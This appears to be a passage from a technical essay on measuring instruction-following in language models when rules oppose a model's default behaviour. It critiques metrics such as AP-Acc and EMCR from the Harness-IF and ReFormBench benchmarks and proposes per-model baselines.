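Adding pressure doesn't lower every model's pass rate enough to leave room for the rule to raise it. Even with the insurance memo, only 0.6% of the questions GPT-5.4 chose were unlawful. And a developer whose users never apply such pressure should not expect the rule to make as much difference as it did under pressure.

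### Why matching random seeds does not reveal the response types

An evaluator can run the same task with and without the rule, which avoids the problem of response types if the model gives the same answer every time, but not if the two runs can differ by chance. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used GPT to simulate survey respondents, argues that researchers can always observe the same simulated person with and without a treatment, but this argument has the same limit.

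Using the same random seed in both arms doesn't solve this. Suppose the outcome of rule A depends on a single choice, which the sampler (the program that picks the model's words) makes by drawing a number between 0 and 1. With one possible sampler, the run passes if the number is below 0.96 with the rule and below 0.90 without it. Matched seeds give both arms the same number, so 6% of runs pass only with the rule and none pass only without it.

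Another sampler could treat the rule arm in the same way but pass a run without the rule if the number is above 0.10. The pass rates are still 96% and 90%, but now runs with numbers below 0.10 (10% of runs) pass only with the rule, and runs with numbers above 0.96 (4%) pass only without it. Changing how the sampler uses its random numbers has moved A from one end of its range to the other without changing the model's behaviour in either arm.

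Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, make the general point that different samplers can give every word the same probability and still give different answers about what the model would have written under another prompt. To get a definite answer, they choose a sampler that adds a random number to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total. This sampler tends to keep the original word unless the new prompt makes that word relatively less likely. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same approach in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. The convention is sensible, but the resulting response types still depend on it.

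In practice, the two runs are harder to compare on long tasks. If the agent writes one extra word early in one arm, every later random number applies to a different decision, and the runs soon have little in common.

Matching seeds can still reduce the number of runs needed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) compared models that shared the same random numbers. Sharing them left each model's average score unchanged but made the difference between scores less noisy when the models tended to succeed and fail together. On standard benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. An evaluator comparing two prompts for one model might get a similar reduction on short answers, but probably a much smaller one on long agent sessions.

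### What repeated runs of each item add

Repeating each item several times in both arms gives the evaluator a pass rate for each item. This can reveal much more about response types than matching seeds. Suppose A's default rate of 90% comes from ten items, nine of which always pass without the rule and one of which always fails. The rule could produce an overall rate of 96% in either of these ways:

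- The failing item now passes 60% of the time, and the other nine still always pass. Exactly 6% of runs pass only because of the rule.
- The failing item now always passes, but the other nine pass only 95.6% of the time. Exactly 10% of runs pass only because of the rule, and it spoils 4%.

The two cases have the same overall pass rates but different pass rates on individual items. In general, the evaluator can calculate the limits for each item separately and then average them. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses measured characteristics of the subjects to derive narrower limits of this kind, and here the item is the measured characteristic. If an item always passes or always fails in at least one arm, its two limits are equal and the evaluator needs no further assumptions.

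Item rates from a few repeats can be misleading, though. If an item passes half the time in both arms, its true lower limit is zero, but with three runs per arm the estimated lower limit will average about 16%, because the formula counts chance gains and sets chance losses to zero. With so few repeats, it is safer to use the item results to look for large drops that suggest a backfire, and to rerun those items.

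Christy and Kowalski show how to get some information even without repeats. In their example, a doctor pays three of six smokers to quit. Two of those three quit, as does one of the three who aren't paid. The six could include zero, one or two people whom payment would deter from quitting. The chance of this exact result would be 40%, 30% or 60% respectively, so the data slightly favour two, though they describe such evidence as weak. Their method also assumes that each person's response type is fixed in advance, which isn't true of an item that the same model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

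### Steerability indices and later measures

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied how far a prompt can change a model's personality from its default. The researchers tested six models on 32 traits, such as conscientiousness. They first asked each model whether it would say various statements, which gave a base profile. Then they told it to follow one or more principles that expressed the trait or its opposite, and asked again.

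Their steerability index measures how much closer the model moved to the extreme that the prompt asked for, divided by the distance between the two extremes. If we describe the profiles as simple rates from 0 to 1, the index is the same as the rule effect. Rule A would score 0.06 and rule B would score 0.60. (Miehling and colleagues actually compare probability distributions, which also represent how uncertain each rate is.)

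The index therefore subtracts the baseline but does not divide by the room the baseline leaves for movement. Phi-3-mini's baseline for openness was almost at one end of the scale, so its index in that direction had to be small even if the model followed the prompt fully. With one principle, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. Part of that gap could come from the model having more room to move away from the traits, and dividing by the room would help check this.

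Blandfort and colleagues instead measure steerability as a change in log-odds. The odds are the number of passes per fail. Rule A raises them from 9 to 24, a factor of 2.7, and rule B raises them from 0.11 to 2.3, a factor of 21. B's effect is about three times A's in log-odds, but ten times A's in percentage points. The log-odds scale treats changes near 0% and near 100% symmetrically. Log-odds are infinite when every run passes or every run fails, so Blandfort and colleagues add half a run to both the pass count and the fail count.

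A pass rate also can't show whether a model overshot the request or changed something else along the way. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, say, harder to read and slightly longer. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1. Their miscalibration score is the error in the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. If a user wants a text's formality to go from 0.2 to 0.6 and it reaches 0.5, the score is 0.25. This resembles the share of room closed, but it also counts overshooting as error.

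Chang and colleagues score side effects separately, as the share of the total change that went in directions the user hadn't asked for. Larger models in the Llama 3 family were better at making the requested change, but side effects stayed high. Even for Llama 3.3 70B, which did best, the median side-effect score was 0.72, where 1 means all of the change was unrequested.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models play a described person. Changing the person's attitude to risk also changed which phone-case colour the model picked. Such shifts still occurred in 38% to 76% of test scenarios when five models were told explicitly that the person had no preference on the unrelated matter, while the intended effect on risky choices stayed at nearly full strength. An evaluator who re-runs a test without the rule can check for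 the same problem by scoring the runs with and without it on a few behaviours that the rule doesn't mention.

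## Scoring only the rules that oppose common defaults

Withholding every rule from every model takes many runs. An evaluator can avoid most of them by withholding the rules from only a sample of models and using the results to label each rule as default-matching or default-opposed. Later models need only the ordinary runs with the rules in place, and the evaluator scores them only on the default-opposed rules. For example, if most models write a documentation file when nobody forbids it, a pass on "write no documentation" is fairly good evidence that the rule had an effect.

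Using this method, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group, who developed Harness-IF, found that all 12 of their models did worse on rules that oppose common defaults. The direction of that result holds up well. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the benchmark's mix of rules, and because opposed rules may be harder for reasons unrelated to defaults.

### How Harness-IF produces its verdicts

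Huang and colleagues had language models propose rules to fill gaps in the library drawn from public instruction files, and people then reviewed the proposals. The rules fall into seven families, including workflow (such as running a check after making a change), output control (such as which language to reply in) and quantitative limits.

The tasks include fixing a bug in a web service and writing a test. Huang and colleagues add each item's rules in places where a developer might put them: the system prompt, a project file, the description of a tool, the description of a skill (a set of reusable instructions for one kind of job) and the user's message. The 60 items use 302 of the library's rules, and 256 of those received at least one verdict.

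There were 2,160 runs across 12 models and three rounds. GPT-5.2 was the judge and decided by majority of three votes. When one failure causes others, the scoring keeps the most serious and marks the rest as not applicable. Otherwise, an agent that never created a file that five rules refer to would fail all five for one mistake.

The runs produced 40,104 verdicts, of which 29,176 were passes, 8,440 were fails, 2,320 were "not applicable" and 168 were partial. The passes and fails make up the 37,616 eligible verdicts.

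Huang and colleagues chose the 60 items from 80 candidates, partly by how well each separated the models. They note that this may make the models look more different than they would on unselected tasks.

### How the rules get their labels

The probe consisted of re-runs on nine builds (specific versions of models) with the rule withheld. A rule got a label from the probe if at least five builds agreed on whether it matched their default, opposed it or did neither. Records of such a majority survive for 287 rules. Most of the other labels come from people's earlier judgements about the rules.

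| Source of the labels | Default-matching | Default-opposed | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine builds | 106 | 170 | 11 | 287 |
| Final labels | 115 | 282 | 245 | 642 |

The final label agrees with the majority for 275 of the 287 rules. Somebody changed the label for the other 12, and no record explains why. Of the remaining 355 labels, 331 match an earlier human label or similar record. The other 24 are of unknown origin, as are the 12 changed labels, which makes 36 in the whole library. Therefore, at least 112 of the 282 opposed labels, and nearly all of the neutral ones, don't come from observed behaviour.

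The paper does not make clear which rules the nine builds saw. Huang and colleagues write that they ran each task with "the target rule withheld", which suggests that they removed one rule and left the rest in place. But they also call this a "zero-injection" probe, and elsewhere they use "inject" for adding an item's whole pack of rules, which suggests that they removed all of them. The second reading is somewhat more likely because it requires far fewer runs. Withholding each of the 287 rules separately would have taken at least 2,583 runs across the nine builds, more than the main experiment, while running all 60 items once with no rules would have taken 540.

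The difference matters because rules can overlap. Most builds might write a documentation file when every rule is removed, so the ban on documentation would be labeled "opposed". But if a request for minimal changes is enough to prevent the file in the scored runs, even without the ban, a pass on the ban would still count as a pass on an opposed rule.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, collected rules from real chats and had models answer 100 tasks without them. It kept a rule only if each of three judges found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. This checks that the default is consistent across many tasks, whereas the five-of-nine vote checks that it is common across models. But the answers came from four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may have different defaults.

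Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) relied on expert judgement instead in *Inverse IFEval*. They listed conventions that developers teach models during training and wrote 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that reverse them. Some questions ask for code without comments or for deliberate spelling mistakes. The experts' choices are plausible, but a model that would have left out the comments anyway can still pass.

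### Accuracy and against-prior accuracy

Huang and colleagues compute two main scores for each model. Accuracy (Acc) is the ordinary pass rate over all eligible verdicts:

Acc = passes ÷ eligible verdicts

Against-prior accuracy (AP-Acc) applies the same formula to the default-opposed rules alone:

AP-Acc = passes on default-opposed rules ÷ eligible verdicts on default-opposed rules

Suppose a model has 3,000 eligible verdicts, 1,550 of them on opposed rules. It passes 2,350 in total, including 1,120 on opposed rules. Its Acc is 2,350 ÷ 3,000, or 78.3%, and its AP-Acc is 1,120 ÷ 1,550, or 72.3%, about 6 points lower.

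Both scores count every verdict equally, so a rule that appears in many items has more influence than one that appears once. Neutral rules count towards Acc but not AP-Acc.

The table gives the results for all 12 models. The last column, which is not in the original results, is an estimate of each model's pass rate on the rules that are not opposed. It assumes that opposed rules make up the same share of verdicts for every model.

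| Model | Acc | AP-Acc | Gap (points) | Other rules (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 | 83% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 | 82% |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 | 83% |
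| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 | 81% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 | 80% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 | 81% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 | 78% |

Every model has a positive gap, and the mean gap is 5.81 points. Each gap stays positive when Huang and colleagues compare the models on identical observations and account for the grouping of verdicts by item.

The ranking hardly changes. Opus 4.7 comes first on both scores, and only three pairs of neighbours swap places: GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 with GLM-5.1, and Seed 2.0 Pro with StepFun 3.5. Some of this stability is expected, because about half of the verdicts behind Acc come from the opposed rules. The differences in Acc between neighbouring models are also too small to resolve with this panel, so the swaps by themselves mean little.

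Opus leads Sonnet by 3.4 points on Acc but by only 0.1 on AP-Acc. Nearly all of its lead comes from rules that don't oppose common defaults, where Opus passes about 94% and Sonnet about 87%. On these figures, a developer whose rules mostly oppose common defaults would have little reason to prefer Opus.

*Inverse IFEval* found much larger changes in rank. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came fifth of 15 models on the ordinary IFEval benchmark and last on the reversed instructions. But the two benchmarks also differ in tasks, languages and scoring, so the conflict with defaults may explain only part of the change. Harness-IF has the advantage of scoring both groups of rules in the same runs.

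### Why the gap depends on the mix of rules

It is tempting to read the gap as the difference in difficulty between opposed rules and other rules. It is always smaller than that, because Acc already includes the opposed rules. Let w be the share of eligible verdicts that are on opposed rules, and let Other be the pass rate on the remaining rules. Acc is the weighted average of the two groups:

Acc = w × AP-Acc + (1 − w) × Other

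Subtracting AP-Acc from both sides gives the gap:

Acc − AP-Acc = (1 − w) × (Other − AP-Acc)

In the worked example, 1,230 of the model's 1,450 verdicts on other rules are passes. That rate, 84.8%, is 12.6 points above its AP-Acc. Because other rules supply 48.3% of all verdicts, they raise the overall pass rate about 6 points above AP-Acc (48.3% of 12.6).

In Harness-IF, 19,449 of the 37,616 eligible verdicts are on opposed rules, so w is 0.517. Dividing the mean gap of 5.81 points by 1 − w, or 0.483, gives a difference of about 12 points. On average, models passed about 72% of the verdicts on opposed rules and 84% of those on other rules. For individual models, the difference ranges from about 7.5 points for GLM-5.1 to 15 for Seed 2.0 Pro.

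The same 12-point difference would produce a gap of 10.8 points in a benchmark where a tenth of the verdicts were on opposed rules, but only 1.2 points if nine tenths were. An evaluator could double or halve the gap by adding or removing easy rules, even if every model treated the opposed rules the same way as before. Gaps from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their mixes of rules are similar.

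The share of opposed rules affects the gap even within Harness-IF. Huang and colleagues recomputed the gap using only the 5,013 verdicts that programs decided without a judge. It was positive for every model and averaged 13.09 points, more than twice the figure for the full panel. They attribute the increase to the kinds of rules that programs can check. But only 977 of these verdicts are on opposed rules, so w is 0.195, and a lower w raises the gap even if the difference between the groups stays the same.

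| | All eligible verdicts | Verdicts decided by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Share on opposed rules (w) | 0.517 | 0.195 |
| Mean gap | 5.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Implied difference between groups | 12.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Pass rate on opposed rules | about 72% | about 72% |
| Pass rate on other rules | about 84% | about 88% |

With the full panel's mix, a 16.3-point difference would give a gap of 7.9 points. The mix accounts for 3.9 to 5.2 of the 7.3 points by which the two gaps differ, depending on whether we change the mix or the difference first. The rest seems to come from the other rules being easier, since the pass rate on opposed rules is almost the same in both columns.

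A report on opposed rules should therefore give the pass rate for each group and the number of verdicts it is based on. Readers can then calculate the gap themselves, whereas they couldn't work out the two pass rates if the report gave only the gap.

### AP-Acc does not subtract a baseline

AP-Acc is the pass rate with the rule in place (p1), calculated only on opposed rules. It is not a rule effect, because it doesn't measure how often the same model would pass those rules without being given them (p0).

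A rule can be labeled opposed on a majority of five of the nine builds, so up to four might satisfy it by default. If every opposed label had only that bare majority, and the evaluated models behaved like the probe builds, p0 could be as high as 44% and the average effect of an opposed rule as low as 72 − 44 = 28 points. If no build ever satisfied an opposed rule unprompted, the effect would be the full 72 points. The true effect is probably nearer the top of this range, because many majorities must have been larger than five, but it can't be determined from AP-Acc alone.

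The gap between Acc and AP-Acc also doesn't measure how many passes were coincidental. For example, two hypothetical models might always fail the opposed rules and always pass the others when given no rules. If one obeys every rule it receives, it scores 100% on both measures and has no gap, although 48% of its passes would have happened anyway. If the other ignores every rule, its Acc is 48%, its AP-Acc is zero, and its gap is 48 points.

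Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores "overstate compliance by a model-specific margin". That margin is Acc minus the pass rate on opposed rules, not the share of the score that models earned by default. A larger margin isn't always a bad sign. Opus and Sonnet do equally well on opposed rules, but Opus has a margin of 7.3 points and Sonnet one of 4.0 because Opus passes more of the other rules.

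Models failed about 28% of the verdicts on opposed rules, but they also failed 16% of those on rules that most builds satisfied by default or that had neutral labels. If the causes of those other failures affect opposed rules equally, the opposition itself accounts for only about 12 of the 28 percentage points, which is fewer than half of the failures on opposed rules.

### Other reasons why opposed rules may be harder

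Some rules labeled "default-opposed" go against a definite habit, such as ending an answer with a summary, while others ask for something that models rarely do by accident. A rule that requires a report of exactly 137 words is of the second kind. Nearly every build will fail the check when nobody mentions the rule, because a report could have many other lengths. Models may also fail with the rule in place, because counting words is hard. The withheld-rule re-run would suggest an opposed rule, and the low pass rate would widen the gap, even though no habit is getting in the way.

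Huang and colleagues compared each model's pass rates on individual rules with the average for all 12 models and found a mean correlation of 0.80. The models therefore tended to do badly on the same rules, which could be because they share habits that conflict with those rules or because the rules themselves are difficult.

*Inverse IFEval* shows how much skill can affect scores. On the English questions, the 22 models scored 62% to 86% at writing code without comments, which mostly requires leaving them out. They scored 6% to 66% on questions that contained a hidden mistake, such as a multiple-choice sum with no correct option. To pass on that sum, a model has to work out the answer, notice that it is missing and point this out. A model that fails may have a habit of always picking an option, or it may never have spotted the problem.

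Liu and colleagues found uneven results across versions of the same rule and suggest related reasons for them. One version may fit the agent's habits better than another, be closer to what the agent would infer from the goal alone, or have more support from clues in the workspace.

The published totals for Harness-IF allow a rough test of some alternatives:

- **Rule family.** Pass rates range from 70.9% for output control to 82.6% for quantitative limits, so opposed rules would do worse if they were concentrated in the harder families. Even if they filled the hardest families completely before any other, the family averages would differ by only about 7 points. Family alone can't account for the full 12.
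- **Placement.** All 1,476 eligible verdicts on rules in the user's own message are on opposed rules, and models passed only 54.5% of them. Pass rates for the other placements are between 74% and 83%. Leaving out the user's message would reduce the difference from 12 points to between 10 and 11.
- **Strength of the wording.** Rules that only state a preference have a pass rate of 90.6%, but there are few of them. Even if none were opposed, removing them would narrow the difference by less than a point.

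These calculations treat each factor separately and can't detect differences in difficulty within a family. The planned release of the verdicts and rule labels should allow a better test that compares opposed rules with other rules of the same family, placement and wording. On formatting rules, where Gao and colleagues drew both groups from the same set of features, Qwen3.6-27B's pass rate was only 3.3 to 4.5 points lower on opposed rules. This result covers one model and a narrower kind of rule, but it suggests that part of the 12-point difference may come from how the groups differ in content.

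Errors in checking could also make a rule look both opposed and hard. Canaverde and colleagues tested four judge models on answers that other models had written either to satisfy a rule or to break it. The judges failed 9% to 15% of the answers written to comply but passed fewer than 2% of those written to break the rule. Some of the failed answers may have broken the rule, since people inspected only a sample. A judge that is too strict about a rule will fail compliant answers both in the re-runs without the rule, which pushes the rule towards an opposed label, and in the scored runs, which lowers AP-Acc.

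The gap between the groups was larger where programs decided the verdicts, which gives some protection against this. A program can also be too strict, for example by accepting only one spelling of a heading, but that seems unlikely to explain a positive gap in all 12 models.

### When a majority label is wrong for one model

A rule that opposes the default of five builds may match the default of the other four. An evaluated model that resembles those four would pass the rule without being told to, and those passes still raise its AP-Acc. A single label per rule also doesn't account for the task or the existing code, either of which can change a model's default.

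Random mistakes of this kind make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a fifth of the verdicts labelled as opposed are on rules that the model has no tendency to break, and it passes 84% of those, as it does with other rules. If it passes 72% of all the verdicts labelled as opposed, it must pass 69% of the truly opposed ones, so the real difference is 15 points instead of 12. Random errors are therefore a poor explanation for a positive gap, but they make comparisons between models less reliable because the labels may fit some models better than others.

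Mistakes that depend on difficulty would have the opposite effect. A person who knows that models often break a rule may label it as opposed partly because of its low pass rate.

Huang and colleagues offer three checks on the labels.

They recomputed the gap for the probe-labelled rules at different agreement thresholds. It was 11.8 points when four or five of the nine builds had to agree, 10.6 with six and 10.2 with seven, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of five. If stricter labels fitted more models, we might expect the gap to grow with the threshold, but it shrank slightly. The mix of rules probably changed too, so the decline is hard to interpret.

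This gap is twice the size of the full panel's. Opposed rules make up 59% of the probe-labelled rules. If they also make up 59% of the verdicts, and both scores cover only this subset, models score about 29 points lower on opposed rules than on the other rules. Nearly all the other rules in the subset match defaults, while most of the non-opposed rules in the full library are neutral. Models therefore seem to do much better on rules that match observed defaults than on rules that oppose them, and including neutral and human-labelled rules in the full panel makes that difference look smaller.

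Some of the builds that voted on the labels are also among the 12 scored models, which could tie the results to those models' habits. Huang and colleagues reply that only 44.1% of the eligible verdicts on opposed rules depend on a label from the probe, so fewer than half can be affected. This addresses the overlap, but the other verdicts depend on earlier human labels (46.5%) or labels of unknown origin (9.4%), so for most of AP-Acc there is no surviving majority of re-runs to show that the rule opposes a default.

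A model that voted on the labels should have a larger gap than one that didn't, because the labels will fit its defaults better. The five models that Huang and colleagues count as part of the probe group have a mean gap of 6.06 points, compared with 5.63 for the seven outside it. This 0.43-point difference is in the expected direction but small, and 12 models are too few to distinguish it from zero.

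The paper is inconsistent about which models belong in which group. Its list of the nine builds includes Claude Opus 4.6, but its count of five shared models is correct only if that build was Opus 4.7. Moving Opus 4.7 to the outside group changes the means to about 5.7 points inside and 5.8 outside, so the overlap appears to make little difference under either grouping.

A model outside the probe group isn't necessarily independent of it. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max are successors to builds in the group, and a developer's models may keep their habits from one version to the next. Only GLM-5.1, Hy3 and StepFun 3.5 come from companies with no build in the group. Their mean gap is 4.99 points, which is below average but still clearly positive.

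These checks support the claim that models in general do worse on rules that oppose common defaults. They give less support to conclusions about a single model, because none of them shows what that model does without the rule. An evaluator using AP-Acc to choose a model should at least withhold a sample of the opposed rules from each candidate and see how often it passes anyway. If two candidates have equal AP-Acc scores, but one passes 5% of the sample by default and the other passes 35%, the rules raised the first candidate's pass rate by 30 points more than the second's.

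## Using each model's own unprompted answer as the baseline

The rule "no bullet points" requires a change from a model that would otherwise answer in lists, but not from one that would write prose anyway, so the rule needs a separate label for each model. An evaluator can set that label by asking the model the same question without the rule and checking whether its answer already complies.

Models' unprompted habits differ enough that each model needs its own baseline. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. With no formatting instructions, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Llama 3.3 70B used none. A ban on em dashes would therefore require no change from Llama. GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words in a second experiment that included such a ban. The newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4 without being told to avoid them,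 so a baseline from one version may not fit a later one. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also found clear differences between models in how often they use bold text, headers and lists.

### How ReFormBench labels each rule

ReFormBench, the benchmark of formatting rules by Gao and colleagues, gives every model its own labels. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 910 questions, 553 from public datasets and 357 written for the benchmark. GPT-5.4 removes any formatting requests from the public ones.
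2. Put every question to each of ten models and keep one unprompted answer per model, or 9,100 in total.
3. Have GPT-5.4 record which of 66 formatting features each answer contains, such as a bullet list, a table or a closing summary.
4. Write instructions that each add three rules to a question. A rule either requires a feature or bans it.
5. Discard the instructions that the ten models find easiest, which leaves 5,000, and give all of these to every model.
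6. For each model, label a rule as opposed if it bans a feature that the model's unprompted answer contained or requires one that the answer lacked. Label all other rules as matching.

The same rule can therefore have different labels for different models. Claude Opus 4.6's unprompted answers had an average of 8.1 of the 66 features, compared with 12.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so a rule that requires adding a feature will tend to oppose Opus's default more often than Qwen's.

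Because step 5 removes the easiest instructions, pass rates on ReFormBench are probably lower than they would be on ordinary formatting requests.

### Two scores from the same answers

The first score, the three-constraint pass rate (TCPR), is the share of instructions for which the model satisfies all three rules. It does not use the labels.

The second is the equal-weight multi-constraint correction rate (EMCR), which uses only opposed rules. Gao and colleagues define a target as one feature that the rules require or ban for a particular question, such as "require headings". Several instructions for the same question can contain the same target, with different details and alongside different rules. A model has corrected a target only if it meets that target in every instruction that contains it.

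EMCR is the average of three correction rates, one each for single targets, pairs and sets of three. A single target counts only if it occurs in at least two instructions. The targets in a pair or a set of three must appear together at least once and cover at least two instructions between them. The set succeeds only if every target in it passes wherever it occurs.

Gao and colleagues give a small example. A model's unprompted answer has a bullet list and ends by inviting further questions, but has no headings. Three instructions for the same question then produce these verdicts:

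| Instruction | Ban bullet lists | Require headings | Ban closing invitation | Matching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | none |
| 2 | pass | fail | not included | 1 pass |
| 3 | pass | not included | not included | 2 passes |

The model satisfies all three rules in instructions 1 and 3, so TCPR is 2/3, or 66.67%. EMCR takes more steps:

- **Single targets:** The model corrects the bullet lists but not the headings. The closing invitation occurs only once, so it doesn't count here. The rate is 1/2.
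- **Pairs:** The pair without headings succeeds, and the two pairs with headings fail. The rate is 1/3.
- **Sets of three:** The only set includes headings, so it fails. The rate is 0.

EMCR is therefore (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or 27.78%, even though the model passed five of the six verdicts on opposed rules. Because of the one failed verdict, one of the two single targets, two of the three pairs and the only set of three count as failures.

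### Why TCPR minus EMCR does not measure coincidence

Like the gap between Acc and AP-Acc, the difference between TCPR and EMCR does not measure how much of the score the model earned by default. If the model in the example had also used headings in instruction 2, TCPR and EMCR would both be 100% and their difference would be zero, even though three of its nine passes would still be on rules that matched its default.

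Most of the difference comes from requiring success in every instruction. In the full benchmark, each target that counts towards EMCR occurs in about four instructions on average. If a model has a 90% chance of passing an opposed rule on each occasion, independently, it has only a 66% chance of passing it all four times.

The table gives the results for all ten models. The last column, which is not in the original results, estimates how often each model passes an opposed rule in a single instruction, based on the published share of single targets that the model failed to correct and the average number of instructions in which those targets failed.

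| Model | TCPR | EMCR | Single targets corrected | Pass rate on opposed rules (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 62.3% | 78.6% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1% | 60.6% | 78.3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.8% | 60.3% | 76.8% | 92% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8% | 55.5% | 74.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 44.8% | 65.8% | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5% | 47.8% | 67.0% | 83% |
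| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 42.3% | 63.7% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.3% | 34.0% | 54.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 40.1% | 62.0% | 78% |

Two pairs of models swap order between TCPR and EMCR. Qwen3.5-9B is below Qwen3-235B on TCPR but 6 points above it on EMCR, and Qwen3.6-27B similarly overtakes DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In both pairs, the model with the higher EMCR passes opposed rules slightly less often (last column), so its higher EMCR doesn't show that it is better at overriding its defaults.

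This is because failures can be spread across many targets or concentrated on a few. Qwen3-235B failed to correct 45% of its single targets at least once, and each of those failed in 1.8 instructions on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 38% and 2.3. Qwen3.5-9B had more failures overall, but they fell on fewer targets, so more of its targets never failed. The models also have different sets of opposed targets, which makes a direct comparison less certain.

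Faghih, Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they reworded benchmark questions (*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, 2026). On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings. LLaMA-3 was 10 points more likely to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, but 9.3 points less likely to answer at least one correctly. A score that requires success every time is useful to a developer whose product breaks after one failure, but it measures consistency as well as the ability to depart from a default.

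### Comparing pass rates on opposed and matching rules

Comparing average pass rates is a fairer way to see whether rules that oppose a model's unprompted answers are harder to follow than rules that match them. Gao and colleagues did this for Qwen3.6-27B by giving it each of the 15,000 rules one at a time. It passed 86.80% of the 7,959 opposing rules and 91.33% of the 7,041 matching ones. When it had to follow three rules at once, the rates fell to 84.05% and 87.30%.

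The 4.5-point difference is small, and some of it may have nothing to do with defaults. Requirements may be harder to follow than bans. For example, adding exactly two headings with given names may be harder than leaving out a table. The opposed group probably has more requirements and fewer bans, because this model's unprompted answers contained only about 8 of the 66 features. Gao and colleagues did not pick features at random, but if they had, a requirement would have opposed the unprompted answer nearly nine times in ten, and a ban about one time in eight.

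Another problem with the labels works in the opposite direction. They are based only on general features, while the judges check the details of each rule. For example, an unprompted answer with three headings counts as matching a rule about headings, even if the rule requires exactly two, called "Facts" and "Issue". Some rules labelled as matching therefore require the model to change its answer, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

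For the same reason, 91.33% is not the rate at which the model would have passed the matching rules by default. An evaluator can estimate that rate by applying each rule's exact check to the unprompted answers. The models have already written those answers, so this requires more judging but no new runs.

### How a single unprompted answer can mislabel a rule

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one unprompted answer per question doesn't show how often a model uses a format. Suppose a model uses headings in 60% of its unprompted answers to a question. A single answer will lack headings 40% of the time, and the evaluator will then label the rule "use headings" as "opposed". In 60% of these cases, a model that ignored the rule completely would still use headings in its next answer and would appear to have corrected its default.

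This is regression to the mean. When we select cases because of one unusual result, the next result tends to be more typical. The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many rules are like this. Suppose the model never uses headings on 50 questions and uses them 60% of the time on another 50. If we sampled one answer per question, we would label the rule as opposed on about 70 questions, including 20 from the second group. If the model answered these 70 again without the rule, it would pass about 12 by chance, or 17%, instead of the 0% we would expect from the label.

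EMCR gives some protection against coincidental passes because it requires a pass on every instruction, but this requirement also makes it hard to interpret. With a default rate of 60%, the probability of passing four times by chance is 13%.

A single answer isn't definitive even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

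Even if a model gives the same answer every time, that baseline applies only to the wording that produced it. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at temperature zero differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings of the same question differed in up to 16.4%. Adding a rule changes the wording too, so a control arm with neutral text in place of the rule is useful here as well.

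### Repeating the baseline

Collecting several unprompted answers to each question helps, but how much depends on how the evaluator uses them. If the model uses headings in 60% of its answers, a majority vote over five answers will still label the instruction "use headings" as "opposed" (contrary to what the model does unprompted) 32% of the time. Applying that label only when all five answers lack headings reduces this to 1%. But a model that uses headings in 20% of its answers would still get the label about a third of the time, and would then pass one run in five even if it ignored the instruction.

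Keeping the rate is better than reducing it to a label. If three of five unprompted answers pass the rule's check, the estimated pass rate without the rule (p0) is 60%, and the evaluator can subtract it from the pass rate with the rule. An evaluator who still wants to report opposed rules separately should use one set of answers to choose them and a fresh set to estimate p0. Using the same answers for both would repeat the selection problem and make the estimate of p0 too low.

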